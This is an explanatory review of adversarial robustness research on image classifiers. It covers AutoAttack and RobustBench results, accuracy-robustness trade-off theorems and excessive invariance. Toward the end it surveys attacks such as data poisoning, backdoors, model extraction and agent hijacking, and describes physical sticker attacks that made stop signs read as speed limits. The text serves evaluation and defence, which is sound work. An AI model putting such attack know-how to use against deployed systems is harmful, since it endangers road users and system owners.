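If every defence needs its own attack, results from different papers are hard to compare. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth tries random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients. An image counts as safe only if all four attacks fail.

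The two versions of PGD differ in the loss they try to increase. One uses the standard loss, which has a weakness. If a model multiplies all its internal scores by 1,000, it gives the same labels, but its probabilities move so close to 0 or 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein's alternative is

−(score of the correct class − highest score of any other class) / (highest score − third-highest score)

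Multiplying every score by 1,000 multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by 1,000, so the result stays the same. The loss is positive exactly when the model gives the wrong label.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the network of Mądry and colleagues and for two defences published in 2020.

| | Mądry network | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.14% | 93.52% | 79.28% |
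| PGD variant, standard loss | 44.75% | 89.48% | 39.99% |
| PGD variant, new loss | 44.28% | 0.00% | 32.34% |
| Smallest-change attack | 44.75% | 0.00% | 79.28% |
| Random search | 53.10% | 35.82% | 20.44% |
| **All four combined** | **44.04%** | **0.00%** | **18.50%** |
| Reported earlier | 47.04% | 31.4% | 52.4% |

A tester who used only the standard loss would have judged Defence A extremely robust, although an attacker could fool it on every image. On Defence B, the smallest-change attack achieved nothing and random search worked best. The combined figure for B is lower than any single attack's because different attacks succeeded on different images. Adversarial training did much better, with the Mądry network scoring only three points below its reported figure.

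Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 models without random components. For all but one, accuracy was lower than the model's original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. Accuracy was also lower than reported in all nine tests of models that used randomness. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not present it as the strongest possible attack.

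This leaves a tension with Tramèr and colleagues' view that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust models by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, addresses it by restricting which models it accepts. A model must generally have non-zero gradients, give the same output each time for the same input, and not run an optimisation loop when it classifies an image. Defences that break these rules often hinder only gradient-based attacks. Outsiders can also submit adaptive attacks, and a successful new attack lowers a model's score, because RobustBench aims to list the best known estimate of each model's robust accuracy.

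The restrictions make the scores more trustworthy but narrow what the ranking covers. An effective defence that uses randomness might one day exist, and it would need a different kind of evaluation. A developer could also tune a model specifically to survive AutoAttack's four methods, so outside attacks remain useful even for models that satisfy the rules.

### The best scores so far

RobustBench ranks models separately for each image dataset and each limit on the attacker. These are the highest robust accuracies in its published tables.

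| Images and allowed change | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ up to 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 up to 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ up to 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, L∞ up to 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

For comparison, a network with ordinary training scores 94.78% on CIFAR-10 without an attack and 0.00% under either of the two CIFAR-10 attacks. An ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet also falls to 0.00% under attack. The defended models are much more robust, but an attacker can still make the best CIFAR-10 model in the first row mislabel about one in five of the photographs it otherwise labels correctly. On CIFAR-100, the attacker succeeds with more than two in five such photographs.

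On CIFAR-10 with the L∞ limit, the highest score rose from 44.04% for the 2017 method to 59.53% for a 2019 model, 65.87% in 2020, 71.07% in 2023 and 73.71% in 2024. It seems not to have risen since. In *VanillaBench*, dated July 2026, Bunzel found 98 robust models in this category, the newest from 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists the 2024 model as first. A better model may exist that nobody has submitted, so the pause in the ranking does not prove that research has stalled.

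The record is slightly uncertain. Bunzel gives a robust accuracy of 75.28% for a model called MeanSparse, which would put it first, but RobustBench's table lists it at 73.10%, which puts it second. The lower figure seems safer to use because a measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true value.

All these models lose some accuracy on unaltered images, and Bunzel's study is mainly about how much. The best classifiers without any defence reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10, so the top defended model's loss is larger than it may look beside an ordinary network of a similar kind, which reaches 94.78%.

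### What more compute and data can buy

The model with 73.71% comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They wanted to know why such a small problem remained unsolved, and whether larger models and more images would solve it. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because the program has to attack every image before learning from it. With ten attack steps, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary round.

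CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, so Bartoldson and colleagues used image generators to make hundreds of millions more. They trained models with between 6 and 316 million weights on different amounts of this data and fitted formulas to the results. If the synthetic images were perfect, one of these formulas would be

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and A, B, E, α and β are constants estimated from the experiments. A larger N or D shrinks the first two terms, but no amount of scaling removes E. Poorer synthetic images raise this floor. In one version of the fit it was 0.48 for perfect images and 0.56 for those of one of the best generators.

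The formulas showed that earlier researchers had trained models that were too large on too little data. With the same training budget as a previous record holder, which had 267 million weights and reached 70.69%, a model with 79 million weights reached 71.59%. A larger budget and 500 million training samples then produced the 73.71%.

The long-term forecast was much less encouraging, with robust accuracy rising slowly and leveling off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fast processors available in 2024. That is many millions of times more computation than their own best model, which had used a little over 10^21 operations. Faster hardware will not close a gap that large soon, and the researchers looked instead to better training methods and network designs.

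They also asked whether the ceiling near 90% comes from the models or from the test. Their best model failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that can classify images, tried to label those 2,629. Assuming the three people would have labeled all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

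Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning they no longer showed the labelled object clearly enough. In 39% of these, the attack had made the picture look like something else, and most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the model. A picture of a horse that has been changed to look like another animal doesn't fairly test whether a classifier recognises horses. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

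Invalid images therefore explain much of the predicted ceiling but only about 28% of the model's current failures. On valid images, the model still scores 17 points below people. The human figures are rough because they come from only three people, all from the research team. The comparison also favours people because the attack was aimed at the model. The forecast is based on one family of networks and one collection of tiny photographs, so the exact ceiling may not hold for road signs or larger images.

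### Do random errors and chosen errors have the same cause?

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Nic Ford and colleagues argue that noise and attack are closely connected problems. A short calculation shows why they might be.

Suppose someone adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each value in an image, and the boundary between right and wrong labels is flat near the image, at an L2 distance d. The noise then crosses the boundary with probability Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the model is wrong on 1% of noisy copies, d is 2.33σ. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the noise typically has length σ√3,072, or about 55σ. A typical noisy copy is therefore about 24 times as far from the image as the nearest error.

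On this account, a model that fails on 1 in 100 noisy copies of an image must already have an error very close to that image, and the attacker only has to go straight to it. Adversarial examples can therefore be explained without unusual pockets of error. To double the distance to 4.65σ, the developer would have to reduce the error rate in noise from 1% to about 2 in a million. Random testing would need hundreds of thousands of noisy copies of a single image to detect errors that rare.

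Real boundaries are not flat, so the calculation can fail for the original image. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a weaker result that holds for an error region of any shape. If the model is wrong on 1% of noisy copies, at least half of all noisy copies lie within 2.33σ of an error. Ford and colleagues also measured how errors on noisy copies were distributed across the CIFAR-10 test images. Even in models trained on noise, most images had many errors around them, so the error rate did not come only from a few difficult photographs.

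If the two kinds of failure have a common cause, training against one should help with the other. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) found some support for this on an artificial visual task with a known true boundary between the classes. Ordinary test errors lay close to that boundary, on images that people would also find hard, while adversarial errors turned up almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Restricting the attacker to images that could really occur in the task reduced adversarial errors by 90%, and training with random noise had a similar effect. The remaining adversarial errors were mostly near the true boundary, like ordinary ones. The controlled task makes the comparison clean but may be much simpler than recognising photographs.

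The link is weaker for disturbances other than noise. Croce and colleagues tested four models on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy simulated fog. The model with ordinary training labelled 74.4% correctly, compared with 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% for the three adversarially trained models. A possible reason is that adversarial training teaches a model to ignore fine detail, where small perturbations can go unnoticed, and to rely on broad areas of light and dark. That would help with noise, which mostly disturbs the detail, but not with fog, which washes out the broad contrasts.

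Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarially trained models, although adversarial training helps on CIFAR-10 when results are averaged over many kinds of corruption. One adversarially trained model in the RobustBench tables scores 82.82% on corrupted images, compared with 73.46% for an ordinary model. Methods designed for corruptions do better, with a best score of 92.78%. A manufacturer who trained a sign reader to resist tiny, deliberately chosen changes would therefore still have to test it in fog, and might find that the training had made it less accurate there.

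## Is less sensitivity always better?

A sign classifier that labels every image "stop" is perfectly insensitive to changes in the image but useless. If 5% of the signs on its route are stop signs, its accuracy and robust accuracy are both 5%. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, use such a constant classifier to argue that testers need to examine accuracy, sensitivity, and invariance (which changes leave the model's output the same).

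Greater stability can even lower accuracy on altered images. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026), a paper on classifiers at the testing stage, points out that this happens when a model is right less than half the time. Suppose a model chooses between two labels and is right on 40% of clear images, and fog flips 30% of its answers at random. In fog it keeps 70% of its right answers and corrects 30% of its wrong ones, so it is right on 0.28 + 0.18 = 46% of images, compared with 40% if fog flipped none of its answers.

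### When a change should matter

Whether a model should react to a change depends on its task. Wing gives the example of a model that recognises cars. A camera used to detect cars on the road should recognise a dented car as easily as an undented one, but a camera used to inspect finished cars in a factory should tell them apart, because its purpose is to find dents. The images and the distance between them are the same for both tasks, so no calculation on the images alone can show how sensitive a model should be. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the dent belongs in the domain of changes for the road camera but not for the factory camera.

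A model that labels an image correctly can therefore go wrong in two ways when the image changes.

| | The right answer stays the same | The right answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| **The model's answer stays the same** | No error | Excessive invariance |
| **The model's answer changes** | Excessive sensitivity | No error, if the new answer is right |

Most research on adversarial examples concerns excessive sensitivity. The opposite failure is excessive invariance, in which a change to the input alters the right answer but not the model's output. For example, speed limit signs for 30 and 80 differ only in a few strokes of one digit. If a car's sign-reading model is insensitive to changes of that size, the car might drive at 80 where the limit is 30.

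Ordinary training can produce this failure. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) showed this with a classifier that can run backwards, from its internal values to an image. The classifier mislabelled 29.5% of ImageNet photographs, about as many as a ResNet-18. Only 1,000 of its internal values, the scores for the classes, determine the label. The researchers combined these scores from one photograph with all the other values from a second, then ran the classifier backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph, but the classifier gave it exactly the same scores as the first. They found a similar weakness in ResNet-152, which cannot run backwards. They set no limit on how much an image could change, so these results don't show that small changes are enough to cause the failure.

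The researchers attribute the problem to the standard loss, which rewards a model for finding enough evidence for the right label but not for using all the evidence. To test this, they added one pixel to each training image of a handwritten digit, whose position identified the digit. A ResNet trained on these images made no errors on them. On new images without the extra pixel, it got 73.8% wrong, although a person could read the digits as easily as before. The reversible network got 57.1% wrong, which fell to 34.7% after the researchers changed the loss to discourage leaving useful information unused.

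### Training against small changes can make the failure worse

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that defences against small perturbations increased excessive invariance. They used MNIST, a standard dataset of small images of handwritten digits, because it was the only image task on which models could withstand fairly large perturbations.

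For each of 100 test images, a program found a similar image of a different digit and altered the original to resemble it more closely, within a set limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled 100 images each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit.

When the program altered only some of the pixels (an L0 attack), it changed the digit that people saw in 55 of 100 images. The successful alterations affected about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. The program succeeded with 21 images when it could change every pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, and with 37 when the limit was 0.4. Alterations by hand succeeded 26% of the time at 0.3 and 88% at 0.4.

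The researchers then checked how often models agreed with people about the new digit. The table covers the program's successful alterations. Binary-ABS is a defence that turns every pixel black or white before classifying the image.

| Alteration | Undefended network | Adversarially trained, limit 0.3 | Binary-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some pixels, by any amount | 80% | 56% | 47% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
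| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | 51% | 16% | 8% |

All five defended models in the study agreed with people less often than the undefended network did, on every kind of alteration. The percentages are rough because the middle row is based on only 21 images. The comparison also depends on which undefended network is used. The one in the 2019 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues agreed with people on 54% of the images in which some pixels had changed, slightly less often than two of the defended models. It agreed with people on none of the images in which every pixel could change.

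Another experiment by Tramèr and colleagues is more convincing because it varied only the strength of the training. They trained networks against limits from 0 to 0.4, and those trained against higher limits agreed with people less often about altered digits. Even networks trained against limits below 0.1 agreed with people less often than undefended networks did.

One of the models they tested came with a mathematical proof that it would label at least 87% of the test images correctly, whatever an attacker did within a limit of 0.4. On the program's 100 alterations at that limit, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 images altered by hand, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it relied on the assumption that the original label was still right after every alteration. That assumption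 is unsafe at a limit of 0.4, which allows the contrast between a digit and its background to fall from 1 to 0.2 and a different digit to appear faintly.

Robust accuracy has the same limitation, because it counts the original label as correct for every perturbation in S. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that such models still do well on ordinary tests because MNIST is too tidy, with centred, straightened digits and few ambiguous ones. A model can use features that predict the label in MNIST but that people would not accept as the reason for it. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, and remains one under perturbations of 0.4.

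A smaller limit helps but does not remove the problem, because the usual distance measures don't match what people see. One of the altered images turns a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, an L2 distance of at most √20, or about 4.5. Haze that changes all 784 pixels by 0.2 has an L2 distance of 0.2 × √784 = 5.6, and the digit stays readable. A model whose label stays the same under every change up to 5.6 has to give the 3 and the 5 the same label, while one whose label is stable only for changes below 4.5 may mislabel the hazy digit. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure without this defect is as hard as building a perfect classifier, since anyone who had one could label each image by its nearest labelled example.

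The same problem occurs with photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks within the usual CIFAR-10 limit made some images invalid, and their preliminary results suggest that the attacks used in training do too. Adversarial training keeps the original labels, so it may teach a network to label a picture "horse" when it no longer shows one. It is still unclear how much this affects performance on larger photographs.

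Training on more varied images is a partial remedy. When Tramèr and colleagues slightly rotated and shifted the digits during adversarial training, the resulting networks agreed with people more often. But the networks trained against large perturbations still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

### A proof that accuracy and robustness can conflict

Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on unaltered images. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) compared networks trained with and without it on CIFAR-10. With changes to the images limited to 8/255, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 41.9% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 92.2% to 79.6%. When half the training images were unaltered, accuracy was 37.6% under attack and 84.7% on unaltered images.

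Better training methods might avoid such losses. Tsipras and colleagues proved, however, that for some tasks no classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust, even with unlimited data. Their example has two equally likely labels, y = +1 and y = −1, and inputs with one strong feature and d weak ones:

- The strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is a small number, and is independent of the others.

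Suppose p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and its sign is right 99.9% of the time. A classifier that relies on the average is therefore more accurate than one that relies on the strong feature, which is right 95% of the time.

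An attacker who can change every feature by 2η = 0.06 can move the mean of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03 when the label is +1, and from −0.03 to 0.03 when it is −1. Their average then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign, and a classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

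The theorem covers every possible classifier. If standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then robust accuracy is at most

δ × p / (1 − p)

against an attacker with an L∞ limit of 2η or more. For p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, this is 0.01 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 0.19, or 19%.

| Standard accuracy at least | Robust accuracy at most (p = 0.95) |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| **99%** | **19%** |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

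The proof rests on inputs in which the strong feature points to one label and the weak features to the other. Without an attack, this happens 5% of the time, and the weak features are right. Under attack, it happens 95% of the time, and the strong feature is right. These inputs look the same in both situations, so a classifier that follows the weak features on them is right without an attack but wrong under one. A classifier with a standard accuracy of 99% can follow the strong feature on at most a fifth of these inputs, because 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2. Under attack, it is then right on at most a fifth of the 95%, which is 19%. If it made some of its 1% of errors on other inputs instead, its accuracy under attack would be lower.

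The result depends on several assumptions. The strong feature must sometimes be wrong, because if p were 1 the classifier could rely on it completely. There must be no other feature that is both reliable and hard to change. The attacker must be strong enough to make the weak features look exactly as they would for the other label. The proof doesn't establish whether photographs meet these conditions.

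People seem to be a counterexample to the conflict between accuracy and robustness, since they recognise objects accurately and small perturbations rarely fool them. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, possibly because models use fragile features that people ignore. They also found that adversarial training could raise standard accuracy when there were few training images, particularly of digits, so the conflict does not arise in every setting.

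### Are real images far enough apart?

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that real image classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. They measured the L∞ distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label.

| Image collection | Usual limit on attacks | Smallest distance between classes |
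|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

In all four collections, the smallest distance between training images of different classes is more than twice the usual limit on perturbation size, once a few duplicate or very noisy images are excluded from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. Distances from test images to training images of other classes are similar.

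They then proved that this separation is enough for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. Suppose any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, and a classifier gives each image the label of the nearest class. If an attacker changes an image by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the label stays correct. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual limit on an attacker's changes.

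Their theorem is compatible with the one by Tsipras and colleagues because the two rest on different assumptions about the data. In the artificial task, the inputs follow normal distributions, which have no bounds, so inputs from the two classes can lie arbitrarily close together. Yang and colleagues assume that the classes are separated, which they consider more realistic for images. But building their classifier requires knowing every image that could belong to each class, and a developer has only a sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not prove that perfect accuracy and robustness are possible on all future images.

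Tramèr and colleagues' results also suggest that a classifier that is perfect by Yang and colleagues' measure would be excessively invariant. By Yang and colleagues' argument, a perfect classifier for the MNIST images could keep its label for any change up to about 0.37, but changes of only 0.3 made people see a different digit in 21 of 100 images. The classes are far apart in the collection partly because it lacks the images in between. This objection is weaker at the smaller limits common in attack research, though some of Bartoldson and colleagues' images were invalid even at 0.031.

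Yang and colleagues' networks did not reach the accuracy and robustness that the theorem allows. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training produced a network that withstood attack on about 93% of the training images but only 44% of the test images. The network could evidently learn to classify the training images robustly, so the main difficulty was doing the same for new images. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, often helped. With one training method, TRADES, it raised standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.6% to 86.4% and robust accuracy from 46.6% to 49.0%. Ordinary training still gave a higher standard accuracy, 93.8%.

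### Has the gap narrowed?

The best defended models have since become much more accurate. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 model is more accurate than the undefended network of Tsipras and colleagues, though about six percentage points less accurate than the best undefended classifiers. It was trained on far more images than the 2018 networks, so the comparison is not an equal one, but it suggests that much of the accuracy lost in 2018 was due to the methods and data of the time.

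*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) supports this explanation, concluding that the hard part is learning robust classifiers that work on new images and that the amount of training data matters a lot. Another approach is to mix an accurate classifier with a robust one, and *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) gives conditions under which the mixture stays correct within the attacker's limit. Neither result shows that the remaining gap will close, and *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024), an overview of the field, still describes high accuracy together with high robustness as "rarely possible".

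*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) traces the conflict to the features that a model uses. Any feature that predicts the label raises accuracy on data like the training data, but robustness requires a model to disregard features that stop predicting the label when conditions change. A model that reads road signs might learn that stop signs usually have a junction behind them, which helps until a stop sign appears at a roadworks barrier. The paper recommends relying on features that cause the label, because these should still predict it when conditions change. That seems sensible where developers know the causes, but for photographs, identifying them may be about as hard as deciding which changes should matter.

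### Comparing defences on more than one property

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) treat such conflicts as a continuing problem in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks and defences. They warn that systems optimised only for accuracy tend to do worse on adversarial robustness and fairness, and that systems optimised for adversarial robustness may be less accurate and less fair. They also list a trade-off between robustness and explainability. They conclude that maximising all these properties at once may be impossible, and that organisations may have to choose which to put first.

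To compare defences, it recommends a method named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. A tester plots each defence by its accuracy and robustness, then rules out any defence if another is better on one property and no worse on the other. The remaining combinations of accuracy and robustness form the Pareto front. Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results are an example, where β is a setting that gives more weight to stability.

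| Training method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.81% | 0.00% | Yes |
| Locally linear regularisation | 91.44% | 22.05% | Yes |
| TRADES with dropout, β = 3 | 86.43% | 49.01% | Yes |
| TRADES with dropout, β = 6 | 84.69% | 52.32% | Yes |
| Adversarial training | 83.51% | 43.51% | No |

Both versions of TRADES are more accurate and more robust than adversarial training, so a developer choosing from this table can rule out adversarial training. The developer cannot rank the other four from this comparison, because each improvement in robustness comes with a loss of accuracy.

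Choosing among them requires judging how common and how harmful attacks will be. If every error mattered equally, ordinary training would produce the most correct labels overall unless attackers altered more than about 10% of the images. Yang and colleagues worry that the designer of a self-driving car may be tempted to forgo robustness altogether, because the car will rarely meet a sign that someone has tampered with. But errors do not matter equally if attackers choose where they happen.

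Adversarial training can also affect fairness: a survey by Tocchetti and colleagues describes research in which it increased differences in accuracy and robustness between classes. Giving some classes more weight in training to reduce these differences lowered overall performance. Poor results on one class can be hard to see in average accuracy, especially if the class is rare. If warning signs for level crossings make up 0.1% of a test set, a defended model could misclassify all of them and lose only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

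The evidence on explainability is more mixed than NIST's summary suggests. Tsipras and colleagues examined which pixels most affected a network's loss. In adversarially trained networks, these pixels tended to follow edges and other features people would notice, whereas in ordinary networks they looked like noise. The researchers call these experiments exploratory, and a map of influential pixels is only one kind of explanation. Still, robustness may make some explanations easier to understand even if it makes others worse.

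The taxonomy advises testers to evaluate all these properties when they assess a new defence. This takes more work and often doesn't show which defence is best, because a new defence counts as an improvement only if it is at least as good as the existing one on every property. A defence that beats adversarial training on accuracy and robustness but misreads more level-crossing signs would not qualify, and a road authority would have to decide how much those signs matter.

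## Does a robust model make a secure system?

When a road authority buys a sign reader, the model is only one part of the system. Cameras supply the images, other software finds and crops the sign in each one, the model labels it, and a control program sets the warning lights. The supplier sends updates over a network, and technicians log in to do maintenance. An attacker who wants drivers to speed through roadworks can try to fool the model, but could achieve the same result with a technician's stolen password, however robust the model is.

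In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues note that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice models form part of larger pipelines. A robust model can therefore belong to an insecure system, and a system with a fragile model can still be secure if its other parts make the model's errors very hard to exploit.

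### Attacks that leave the input alone

The 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues has an index of 15 attacks on predictive AI, which includes classifiers such as the sign reader. Only two of them, evasion and black-box evasion, consist of altering an input so that the model gets it wrong. ("Black-box" means that the attacker cannot see the model's weights.) A robust accuracy score leaves out the other 13, although the count doesn't show how common or harmful each attack is.

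Most of the other entries do not require changing the images that the model receives in use. The table groups the main ones and shows how they apply to the sign reader.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Possible effect on the sign reader |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Adds or alters training examples | The model confuses two particular signs, or becomes less accurate in general |
| Backdoor | Uses training to plant a hidden response to a chosen mark, called a trigger | The model reads every sign correctly until one carries the trigger |
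| Model extraction | Collects the model's answers to many inputs and builds a copy from them | The attacker has a working copy without breaking into the supplier's computers |
| Extraction of data | Uses the model's answers to learn about its training data | An outsider finds out which photographs the supplier used |
| Supply-chain compromise | Tampers with a component before the developer obtains it | The supplier builds its product on a model that already has a backdoor |

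Poisoned examples can be hard to spot. In what the taxonomy calls clean-label poisoning, their labels look right, so checking the labels doesn't reveal the attack.

A robustness test is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, even though the attacker activates it by changing the input. If the trigger is a bright square in the corner of a sign, a test that changes each brightness value by at most 8 steps out of 255 will not produce it, and the test photographs won't contain it either. A model can therefore have high robust accuracy and a working backdoor.

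In an extraction attack, every image the attacker sends may be an ordinary photograph, and every answer may be correct. If anything, the model's accuracy and stability make the attacker's copy better. The taxonomy also lists several ways to extract data. Reconstruction recovers training examples, membership inference reveals whether a particular record was among them, and property inference reveals general facts about the training set.

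Another entry, the energy-latency attack, changes the input to make the model use more time or power. The label may still be right, so a tester who checks only labels would miss the attack.

Vassilev and colleagues add that the impact of an attack may depend on weaknesses in the infrastructure around the model as well as in the model itself. This is especially true of agents, AI systems that use software tools to take actions such as sending email or changing files. An attacker who gains control of an agent can do whatever its accounts permit, so limiting those permissions reduces the harm even if the model is no harder to fool.

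The 2025 edition covered agent security in less than a page. The draft of the next edition, which Vassilev and colleagues released on 9 November 2026, focuses on attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them. According to NIST, it also adds a separate index of those attacks. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December, so the index may still change.

### From altered pixels to a real stop sign

In most adversarial robustness experiments, a program edits the pixel values in an image file. An attacker at the roadside can't edit that file, so they have to alter a road sign and rely on the camera to pick up the change.

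Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) tested whether this works in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They expected several obstacles. The distance and angle change as a car approaches, a camera may miss very faint changes, and printers reproduce colours imperfectly. The attacker also cannot control the background, which most digital attacks alter along with the object.

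The researchers built two classifiers. One recognised 17 kinds of US road sign and was right on 91% of its test images. The other recognised German signs, with US stop signs substituted for the German ones, and was right on 95.7%. They looked for alterations that would cause misclassification across many views of the same sign. They applied some of these as a poster covering the whole sign and others as black and white stickers resembling graffiti or abstract art.

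In the laboratory test, the researchers photographed the stop sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) away. An attack counted as successful only if the classifier gave the speed limit they had chosen in advance and also labelled an unaltered sign correctly from the same position. In the drive-by test, they filmed the sign with a smartphone mounted on a car, starting about 250 feet (76 metres) away and driving at up to 20 miles per hour (32 km/h). They classified every tenth frame.

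| Alteration to the stop sign | Classifier | Laboratory | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Abstract-art stickers | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Graffiti stickers | US signs | 66.7% | No result given |
| Abstract-art stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

The first classifier made no errors on unaltered stop signs in either test, so the alterations caused its mistakes. Eykholt and colleagues point out that a car would probably combine the labels from several frames by majority vote, but voting would not have helped when more than four frames in five were labeled as the wrong sign. The graffiti stickers succeeded less often, but they are more worrying than their average suggests. All five of their failures occurred within 10 feet of the sign, and they worked from all seven positions farther away, so a car might not read the sign correctly until it had almost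 no room to stop.

Eykholt and colleagues concluded that defences should not rely on the physical world to disrupt an attack. The experiment also shows that a standard robustness score is a poor measure of resistance to such an attack, because the stickers turn parts of the sign from red to black or white, a far larger change than a limit of 8 steps out of 255 allows.

The results don't show that the stickers would make a car run a stop sign. The researchers used the classifiers' weights to design the attack and left open whether it would work without them. They also cropped each image by hand. When they cropped partly at random, the share of images labeled as the chosen speed limit fell to 70% for the US classifier and 60% for the German one, although the classifiers still mislabeled 90% and 100% of the images, respectively.

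A car also needs a detector, which finds the sign in the whole scene before or while labelling it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the altered signs did not fool the detectors in common use. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method did fool the YOLO detector. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) reviews the dispute and cautions that what works on digital images often fails on physical objects. It also proposes a different attack that puts a dotted sticker on the camera, so the attacker does not have to touch the sign.

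In Avižienis and colleagues' terms, the 2017 experiment produced component failures. No driving software acted on the labels, so the experiment could not show whether a map or a second sensor would have prevented a system failure.

### Would an attacker bother?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign could knock it over. This works against every classifier, in any light and from any angle, and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the designers of self-driving cars have to deal with missing ones anyway. An attacker might still prefer to put stickers on the sign, since a road crew will probably replace a fallen sign sooner than one with graffiti on it. But the stickers would only need to look like graffiti, so the attacker would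 not have to keep the change small.

Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers on defences use the same rules, under which the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only by a small distance, such as an L∞ distance of 8/255. To see which attackers might face such rules, they described five kinds of limits on attackers and looked for a realistic example of each.

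| What the attacker can submit | Realistic example |
|---|---|
| A version that people cannot tell from the original | None found |
| Any version that preserves the content | A pirated boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter and remain watchable |
| Anything that would not arouse suspicion | A disguise that gets a banned person past face recognition while guards look on |
| Anything that delivers a payload | Spam, or malware that still runs |
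| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Faint changes would often help an attacker, such as by delaying discovery, but the attack did not depend on them in any of the examples. Video pirates, for example, crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers tolerate the visible changes.

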